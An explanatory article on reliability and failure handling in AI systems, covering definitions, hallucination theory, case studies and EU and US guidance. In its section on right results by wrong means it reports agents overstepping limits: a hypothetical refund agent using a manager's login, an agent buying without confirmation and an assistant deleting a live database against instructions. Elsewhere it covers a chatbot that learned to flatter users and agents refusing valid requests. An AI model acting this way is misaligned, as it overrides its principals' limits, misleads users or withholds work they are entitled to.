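# Reliability and failure handling in AI systems: preventing failures and limiting their harm

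## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The idea comes from engineering, where it applies to brakes, aircraft controls and telephone networks. It also applies to AI systems, which are programs that learn from data to recognise images, steer cars or answer questions. Reliability matters most for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, because an agent's mistake can delete a file or spend money before anyone has checked it. Every AI system fails sometimes, so its designers have to decide which failures to prevent and how to notice, contain and repair the rest.

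The definition appears in ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international standard on the vocabulary of trustworthiness, and the US standards agency NIST adopted it in its AI risk framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists reliability alongside other requirements for a trustworthy system, such as security, privacy and fairness.

We can judge whether a system performs "as required" only if somebody has decided what is required. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. If the shop's only instruction is to treat customers fairly, nobody can tell whether refunding a jacket returned after 45 days is a failure. If the shop sets a 30-day limit, the refund is clearly a failure. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on safety engineering, argues that without requirements, stated or assumed, any behaviour is acceptable and nothing can fail.

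Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, allows the "given time" to be measured in operating cycles or distance as well, as long as the unit is clear. For a refund agent, the natural unit is the request. Reliability depends heavily on the length of the interval. If the agent handles each request correctly with a probability of 99.9% (an invented figure), independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a failure.

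Conditions include how people operate the system, the load on it, its surroundings and its maintenance. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, *Engineering a Safer World* would not call the brakes unreliable, since no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. This is fair to the designer, but it also lets people call almost any system reliable by excluding enough awkward cases from the conditions. A claim of reliability is therefore only as useful as the operating limits stated with it, meaning the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the designers built and tested the system.

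### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which the system departs from its required behaviour. A fault is a defect or disturbance that can cause a failure, such as bad training data, a software bug or a tool that times out. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the two, defined as a wrong internal state that may affect the system's external behaviour.

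Suppose the shop's table of return periods has a wrong entry for shoes, 90 days where it should have 30. The fault is dormant until a customer sends back a pair on day 40. The agent reads the table and marks the request as eligible, which is an error. The error becomes a failure if the money leaves the account, but not if a separate check of the order date blocks the payment first. Many faults never cause a failure, so a count of failures is a poor guide to how many faults a system contains.

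Standards use "fault" and "failure" differently from Avižienis and colleagues. Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required, which results in a fault, and Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines a fault as the inability that follows. For Avižienis and colleagues, a fault can lead to a failure, but they also observe that a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. Faults and failures therefore alternate from component to system, and the two vocabularies mostly divide the same chain of cause and effect at different points.

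A failure can't always be traced to a broken part. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant. A search tool retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. None of the three seems to have failed when examined separately.

### Accuracy, robustness, resilience and safety

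People often use these four words as if they meant reliability, and each of them means something else.

Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Two refund agents might each decide 90% of requests correctly (invented figures again) but make different kinds of errors. The first gets every gift card request wrong, a tenth of the total, and everything else right, while the second makes errors at random. The shop can send gift card requests to a member of staff and leave the rest to the first agent, but it can't safely leave any request to the second. If the second agent is given the same request five times, it will be right all five times in only 59% of cases.

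In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between accuracy and reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used one set of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service tasks, and ran every task five times. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose clearly while overall reliability improved only a little. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used only two benchmarks and the researchers chose which measures to average into the overall reliability score. There is less doubt that accuracy and reliability can change separately.

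Robustness is the ability to keep up performance when inputs or conditions vary. *Tutorial*, a short overview of safe and reliable machine learning (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), describes a model that learned to diagnose pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays. It did well on that hospital's images but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. If its designer had limited it to the first hospital, the model could have counted as reliable there without being robust. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, points out that any model that sorts inputs into classes has some inputs close to the border between two classes, where a small change flips the answer. It is therefore useful to specify what a model is robust against, such as fog or a tilted sign.

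Resilience is the ability to withstand a disturbance, lose function gradually if necessary, and recover. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how it differs from robustness. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to a company statement in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The cars were therefore robust to a dark light, but they also sent requests for confirmation, and so many dark lights at once produced a backlog. Fortune (2025) reported that cars stood waiting in streets that were already full and that the company suspended the service for a time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) plausibly attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, which is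 the kind of disturbance that resilience is about.

On the definition that NIST quotes, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A reliable system can still be unsafe if its specification is wrong. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because of a feature named "rolling stop". According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, the company had designed the feature to take a car through an all-way stop without fully halting. The car had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour and detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, among other conditions. Tesla knew of no collisions, but NHTSA (2022) treated the failure to stop as a danger in itself. Making the software more reliable would not have removed that danger, because the feature was designed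 to let cars through without stopping.

A system can also be unreliable but safe because it stops. If the refund agent loses its connection to the order records and refuses every request for an afternoon, it fails hundreds of customers but issues no wrong refunds. Engineers call this a safe state, a condition in which they expect the system to do no harm. That expectation can be wrong, because stopping is much less safe at an intersection than in a parking bay. Fortune reported that some of the Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

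Safety and reliability can conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

Researchers disagree about whether a system that follows a bad specification has failed, a question the Tesla case raises. Leveson argues that it has not. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the spacecraft crashed. Avižienis and colleagues would still call the crash a failure, because they hold that a service also fails when the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for.

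The second view has a practical advantage for AI because the written specification of a learned model is rarely complete. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international survey of AI safety research, separates specification (defining the desired behaviour) from validation (checking whether that definition meets the needs of users and society). Its main example is a chatbot trained to say things users approve of. The chatbot learns to flatter, which satisfies the training target, and the survey links such behaviour to psychosis and suicide among users. Neither the flattery nor the harm would count as a failure if failure meant only a departure from the training target. A drawback of the wider view is that someone has to judge what the developers should have specified, and people will sometimes disagree.

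### Right results by wrong means

An agent can also reach the right result in a way that nobody allowed. Pan and colleagues count unacceptable processes as failures, along with incorrect outcomes, and their examples include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $100 on its own, but it uses a manager's login to pay a customer the $140 that the shop owes (invented figures). A test that checks only the amount would record a success, although the shop also required the agent to stay within its limit. The agent could use the same login to pay a wrong refund, bypassing the approval step that would have caught the error.

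Real AI agents have acted without permission. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that bought something without the user's confirmation, and an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Neither failure would have been much less serious if the purchase had been a good one or the database out of date.

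Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if it follows invalid reasoning. This stricter rule is harder to apply. An unauthorised payment leaves a record, but, as they acknowledge, a language model may write out its reasoning after the fact to justify its answer, so reasoning that looks sound does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer. The rule makes most sense where the reasoning authorises an action, such as a payment, and someone can check its steps against the order records.

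Judging a system by its process also gives it credit for abstaining, which means declining to answer or act because it is likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or passes the case to a person. The same behaviour would count as a failure if accuracy were scored with every unanswered request marked wrong.

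Abstentions have to be justified, though. An agent that declines to handle every request never pays the wrong amount, but it is useless. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 requests and declines to handle 60 because the receipts are illegible. If the shop's rules send illegible receipts to staff, all 60 abstentions are correct. If the agent also declines to handle 300 requests with clear receipts, those 300 are failures, however cautious they look. Whether an abstention is acceptable can also depend on how many happen at once. It is sensible for one Waymo car to ask for confirmation at a dark junction, but if a whole fleet asks at the same time, the waiting cars can block traffic across a city.

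### From prevention to repair

Work on reliability follows a sequence of preventing failures, detecting those that still occur, limiting their harm, and repairing the cause. Prevention is any measure that makes a failure less likely, such as testing the refund agent on last year's orders before it handles this year's. Mitigation is any measure that reduces the harm from a failure after it occurs. An alarm may alert staff when a refund exceeds the price of the order, a delay on payments gives them time to cancel it, and afterwards someone corrects the faulty table and tests the agent again. The steps overlap in practice. For example, a cap on total refunds per day limits the loss even if nobody has detected a failure.

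Saria and Subbaswamy adapted an early version of this sequence from reliability engineering to machine learning. Their three principles were failure prevention, failure identification and monitoring, and maintenance, meaning fixing or addressing failures when they occur. Prevention covered inadequate data, differences between the training and deployment environments, flawed models and poor documentation. To identify failures, they proposed checking each new output and rejecting it if the input was far from the training data or the model had done badly on similar cases. They described maintenance as largely an open problem.

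The tutorial's scheme has no separate category for limiting harm, probably because it dealt with models that classify things or predict numbers, where rejecting a doubtful output often stops the harm as well. Rejecting an output can't prevent the harm once an agent has acted on it, for example by sending money.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on which system one considers. Suppose the refund agent looks up orders through one service and has a second as a spare. If the first service fails and the spare takes over, the spare mitigates the lookup service's failure and prevents a failure of the agent as a whole. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the component's failure is a fault in the larger system, and the redundancy keeps that fault from causing a failure there. Similarly, a clerk who reverses a wrong refund the same evening mitigates the agent's failure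 and prevents an error in the shop's accounts.

Avižienis and colleagues also describe a drawback of the spare. Because it hides the first service's failure, the shop may not notice that the agent no longer has a spare. Customers notice nothing until the second service fails too, so the shop needs an alarm on the lookup service even while every refund is correct.

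## Why no AI system is free of failure

An AI system can fail even if its developers were careful. They can't anticipate every situation it will face, and conditions change after testing. A model that learns from examples also makes some errors for statistical reasons, and systems that each work as designed can cause harm in combination. Better engineering reduces all of these problems, but some much more than others.

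### Incomplete specifications

Under the shop's 30-day limit, the refund agent should refuse a jacket returned on day 45, but the limit doesn't cover what to do if the courier lost the parcel for three weeks. The shop can add a rule for late parcels and another for recalled goods, but sooner or later two rules will conflict. If recalled goods always qualify for a refund and worn goods never do, someone has to decide about a recalled jacket that the customer has worn. The agent may receive that request before anyone has decided, and unless it abstains, it will do whatever its training happens to make likely.

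Even small, artificial specifications contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark whose designers wrote both the rules and the answer key. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, the agents' accuracy rose clearly, so some of their apparent failures had been mistakes in the specification. The agents also looked better calibrated, because they were no longer counted as overconfident when they were sure of a right answer that the key marked wrong.

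Researchers disagree about how to respond to an inadequate specification. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compared three research communities by how likely each expects a system to fail and whether the system can fail safely. On their account, AI safety researchers wanted an agent to learn human values so well that it would do the right thing even in situations its designers had not considered. If that didn't work, these researchers had little to offer beyond an off-switch. Researchers on fairness expected some failure, because people disagree about what is fair, and wanted those affected to be able to contest decisions. Engineers of machines that operate around people tried to make failure both unlikely and safe. AI safety research has broadened since 2021, but many researchers still hope that systems can learn the specification from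 people. That would help with the lost parcel, where most people would agree on the answer, but less with the worn jacket, because the customer and the shop want different things.

### Conditions that change after training

The pneumonia model in Saria and Subbaswamy's example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. It measured how often a model gives a higher score to an X-ray with pneumonia than to one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on X-rays from the first two institutions reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

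The model had probably learned something about hospitals as well as lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a separate network could tell which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built some training sets in which the two institutions had equal rates of pneumonia and others in which the rates differed about tenfold. The unequal rates raised the model's score on images from the two training institutions, but not on those from Indiana.

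Performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in only three of five comparisons. Models trained at a single institution did worse at the other large one but not significantly worse in Indiana, so Saria and Subbaswamy's summary that the model fails at two other networks is a little too strong. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and a moderate drop is hard to detect with so few cases.

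More varied training data would help, but developers can't collect data from every place where people will use a system. As Saria and Subbaswamy point out, some of those places are unknown during training or don't exist yet. People may also use the system for something its developers never intended, especially if the documentation is poor. The system can also change the conditions it operates in. For example, if customers learn that the refund agent accepts a photograph as proof of damage, more of them may send doctored photographs.

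Language models learn from much broader data than the pneumonia model did, and they cope well with some kinds of change. In their 2026 tests of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues gave tools a 20% chance of failing, altered the names and formats of data, and reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Most models did nearly as well with failing tools and altered formats as without them, although the tests covered only some of the changes that happen in real use. Rewording caused more trouble for many models, and the newest were mostly only modestly better at handling it. This is a problem for a refund agent, because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

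### Statistical errors

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

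A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to any piece of text. Anyone can turn a base model into a judge by accepting every statement whose probability is above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues imagined giving this judge a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. They proved that

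err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the base model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the test (the letters stand for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, |E| is the number that are wrong, and the threshold is 1/|E|. δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution.

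The proof considers the two mistakes a judge can make. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a fairly high probability, which means the model will sometimes write it. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model has to give the right total probability to everything below the threshold, and true statements can account for only a little of that total, so most of it goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

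A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and δ is 1% (both invented figures), at least 18.5% of the model's answers will be false.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The bound is also useful only if δ is small. They argue that pretraining tends to make it small, because rescaling the probabilities of a model with a large δ would improve its predictions. They cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. This limits the argument, because the models people use have all had later training. The bound is also close to zero where a model can easily distinguish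 valid from invalid output, as with spelling.

Facts without any pattern are the hardest to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. The result extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know". The full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training data grows, from almost 12 percentage points for a million examples to about half a point for a billion, so the 20% figure is a good guide only for very large training sets.

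Other errors come from a model poorly suited to the task, and a better model can remove them. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through the word letter by letter, counts correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, suggests that invented references may belong here too. Publications usually appear many times in training data, so rarity doesn't explain why models invent references. A neural network may just be worse than a database at storing titles.

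According to Pan and colleagues, a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. The case illustrates statistical error, because a model can learn what a reference looks like much more easily than which references exist. The failure was also avoidable, since anyone could have looked up the references before the report went out.

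Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model need not hallucinate. Their example is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and it doesn't contradict the bound because it isn't calibrated in the required sense. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered.

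Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of abstaining because the usual tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. In the 2026 paper, they tested a remedy on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

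### Harm from parts that work

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems affect one another in unexpected ways, and the steps follow so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Small failures will eventually combine into a large one, he argued, and extra safety devices may add to the complexity. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

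Leveson goes further and argues that an accident can happen without any failed component, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Suppose the refund agent pays whenever the warehouse software records a returned parcel, and the warehouse software records the return again whenever staff move the parcel to another shelf. The customer then gets two refunds even though both programs follow their specifications, so making either program more reliable would not help.

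*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI. Safety depends on how the AI model, its users and the organisations around them interact, so testing the AI model alone cannot establish it. A person or program that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of how the process behaves. Accidents often happen when this model of the process is wrong.

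One of Dobbe's examples is a crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a car using Tesla's Autopilot feature hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US accident investigators found that the car's automation was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path and could not do so, and that its design let a driver stop paying attention for long periods. They also blamed both drivers, so the crash is not a pure example of harm without failure. But the automation was working as designed, and the Tesla's driver probably expected more from it than it could do.

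*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024, involved a more ordinary failure. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel to a family funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay damages.

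Pan and colleagues classify the Air Canada case, like the Deloitte report, as mainly a failure of a technical component. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, perhaps through the kind of guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, though an outdated script could have produced the same answer. But the case also shows how parts of a system interact. The chatbot gave one policy and the staff applied another, and nothing checked that the two matched. The customer had no reason to suspect a difference, so he relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money when the airline didn't honor it.

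Leveson's approach is more hopeful than Perrow's because it treats such accidents as something designers can control. Designers identify states that the system must never enter and impose constraints that keep it out of them. A limit of one refund per item would stop the double payment whichever program caused it. Constraints can also be legal or organisational. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family, which would have led them to require a proper way to contest it. The weakness of the approach is that someone has to think of the dangerous state first, and a list of hazards can be as incomplete as any other specification.

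### Will more capable systems stop failing?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so nobody needs to study reliability separately. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report full confidence in every answer. Similarly, a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors for one group of people than for another.

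A good deal of evidence supports the objector. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. In customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. A more capable agent may also fill gaps in its instructions sensibly, for instance by inferring that a lost parcel isn't the customer's fault.

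Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Accuracy and reliability can still differ until models are perfect. But harder benchmarks don't matter much to a shop that only needs an agent to handle refunds. If the agent becomes almost perfect at refunds, the shop may reasonably stop worrying about how it does on anything else.

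An AI system that rarely makes errors can still make them. Suppose an improved agent makes one error in 100,000 requests, where its predecessor made one in 1,000 (invented figures). A shop with 20,000 requests a year goes from 20 errors a year to one every five years, so wrong refunds become a minor issue for that shop. But a company that runs the same agent for thousands of shops and handles 50 million requests a year still has 500 errors. If one of them deletes a shop's order records, that shop is badly harmed despite the low average error rate. People may also give a better agent more authority and check it less. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviews the output, and an agent that works alone has no such protection.

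Some causes of failure also lie outside the model. However capable it is, a model cannot find a birthday that nobody recorded, or satisfy both a customer and a shop that want opposite things. A very capable agent might detect that the warehouse software records parcels twice, but only if it has access to those records and a reason to check them.

Designers can make certain errors impossible, and machine-checked proofs are the clearest example. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. If the checker is sound, any proof that passes is correct, even if the system that wrote it is unreliable. Programmers can use the same method to prove that a payment program never refunds the same order number twice. But the proof guarantees only that statement, so if the shop issues a new order number whenever a customer changes an address, the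 program can still refund the same jacket twice.

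## What trustworthy-AI guidance and law ask of designers

Four official texts cover what designers should do about AI failures. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is law, but its rules on reliability, including *Article 15*, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft technical standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, would turn part of the Act into a working procedure.

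All four call for both prevention and mitigation. They differ mainly on whether one has to come before the other.

| Text | Prevention | Mitigation | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Preventative approach to risks; accurate, reliable and reproducible results | Fallback plan | None |
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable system; attention to safety from early design | Safe failure; ability to shut down or intervene; incident response | Free choice of measures, but the most serious risks first |
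| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Design that eliminates or reduces risk | Controls on remaining risk; backup or fail-safe plans | Design, then controls, then information for users |
| CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18228 | Inherently safe design | Protective measures | The same, as an explicit hierarchy |

### The EU ethics guidelines

An expert group on AI published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. One of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI is "technical robustness and safety". To meet it, developers should take a "preventative approach to risks", so that a system reliably behaves as intended, and should minimise unintentional and unexpected harm and prevent unacceptable harm.

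Minimising a harm, unlike preventing it, allows some of it to remain. If the refund agent occasionally refuses a valid $20 refund, the shop has done enough once it has made such refusals as rare as it reasonably can. Publishing customers' bank details is more likely to count as an unacceptable harm, and for that a low rate isn't good enough. A trained model always has some chance of error, so the surest way for the shop to prevent the leak is to give the agent no access to bank details.

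The expert group did not define unacceptable harm, so developers have to decide which harms qualify. The European Commission's web summary further blurs the distinction between minimizing and preventing harm by applying "minimized and prevented" to unintentional harm.

The same requirement includes a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. A system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. A fallback fits the preventative approach because people have to prepare it before the failure happens. If the refund agent loses its connection to the order records, it can pass requests to staff only if the shop has already built the handover and has staff available. The expert group wanted stronger safety measures where the risk is greater, but it didn't rank prevention above fallback.

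From June to December 2019, the Commission piloted a checklist that accompanied the guidelines. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes some of the pilot questions. Developers had to consider the likely impact if their system gave wrong results, became unavailable or produced socially unacceptable results such as discrimination. They also had to say whether they had defined thresholds for starting a fallback plan and whether they had tested the plan.

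The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), followed in July 2020. Its questions cover tested fallback plans for errors of any origin, the handling of low-confidence results, duplicate systems that can take over, and a way to stop an operation safely. Developers fill in the list themselves, and most questions are about whether a measure exists. A shop could truthfully answer that its agent hands doubtful requests to staff, even if it defined "doubtful" so narrowly that the handover never happens.

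### NIST's framework

In its diagram of trustworthy AI, NIST makes "valid and reliable" the base for the other characteristics because it considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. On this view, an agent that refuses every refund isn't trustworthy, however safe it is. This doesn't mean designers should finish all their preventive work before they start on mitigation.

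NIST recommends both preventing failures and limiting their harm. Designers can prevent failures and dangerous conditions by considering safety from the planning stage, and thorough simulation and testing in the field of use also help. For the failures that remain, NIST recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, modify it or have a person intervene. NIST also says a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

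NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibilities and sets its tolerance for risk ("govern"), establishes how people will use the system and what could go wrong ("map"), tests the system ("measure"), and deals with the risks ("manage"). Once governance is in place, the organisation may carry out the functions in any order, although NIST expects most organisations to begin with mapping.

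After mapping, the organisation should know enough to decide whether to build or use the system. NIST also recommends considering alternatives without AI, which would prevent AI failures entirely. The shop might find that a simple program can handle every refund within the 30-day limit, and that it needs the agent only for unusual requests.

Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. The organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. "Mitigate" seems to include prevention, which isn't listed separately. For gift card fraud, the shop could add an identity check, buy insurance, stop the agent from handling gift cards, or accept the losses.

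NIST advises organisations to rank risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, treating possible deaths and serious injuries as the most urgent. Under its guidance, someone must have the responsibility and the means to deactivate a deployed system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The organisation should also have procedures for recovering from previously unidentified risks.

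NIST is revising the framework and describes the new version only as "in progress". In July 2025 a White House plan instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These subjects are not central to the passages on reliability, but the revision may change more than the plan requires. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

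US guidance on what to do after a failure is less developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed incidents, including malfunctions and unintended actions. (The agency uses "SI" there to mean "super intelligence".) The future work it lists includes updating the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. For example, if a model developer, a software company and a shop all contribute to one refund agent, it may not be obvious who should switch it off.

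### The AI Act

The Act's rules on reliability apply to high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as key examples. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but software that ranks the shop's job applicants normally would be. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name.

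Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, estimates them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, and repeats the process as actual use produces new evidence. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it gives the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

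Suppose a hiring tool gives applicants low scores because they took a year off to care for a child. The provider could change the design by retraining the tool so that such gaps no longer affect the score. If some effect remained, it could add a control by having the tool send every rejected applicant with a gap to a recruiter. It would also describe the problem in the instructions for use, but a warning there would not be enough if retraining was feasible.

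Article 9 implies an order among measures, though it contains no explicit ranking. Its controls are for "risks that cannot be eliminated", so a provider can hardly choose them in place of a feasible design change. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, says instead that Article 9 sets no priorities among measures and that only standards such as prEN 18228 do.

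The sequence doesn't quite put prevention before mitigation, though, because a design decision can limit harm and a control can prevent failures. If the shop builds its refund agent so that it can never pay more than $100, that design decision limits the loss from a wrong refund but doesn't make wrong refunds rarer. A separate program that checks the order date and blocks a wrong payment is a control, and it prevents the failure. Article 9 therefore leaves partly open whether a provider should spend its next month making failures rarer or making them less harmful.

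The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If a hiring tool has 20 separate defects, each of which wrongly excludes one applicant in 10,000 (invented figures), together they exclude about one in 500. According to VDE, a provider may not place a system on the market if its overall residual risk is not acceptable.

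Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The word "reliability" does not appear in the article, and consistent performance is the closest requirement to it. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

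EU AI Act Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people and other systems. If the refund agent were a high-risk system, this would cover errors such as the warehouse software recording one returned parcel twice. Providers may use redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, to make a system robust, but they are not required to. If a system keeps learning after release, they must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. Otherwise, a hiring tool that learns from the records of people hired on its advice could reinforce its bias every year.

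Recital 75 gives an example of a fail-safe plan, a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. (A recital sets out the reasons for a law and doesn't create duties of its own.) Such a mechanism works only if the designers have stated the boundaries and the system can detect that it has crossed them. The designers also need to know that stopping is safe, which it wasn't when the Waymo cars halted in the middle of intersections. Other parts of the Act require human oversight, which may include a way for people to stop the system.

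The EU has since come closer to naming a harm that it regards as unacceptable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator must have reasonable safeguards that demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and must correct the safeguards when people get around them. So the provider doesn't have to make the generator infallible, but it does have to plan for the cases that get through.

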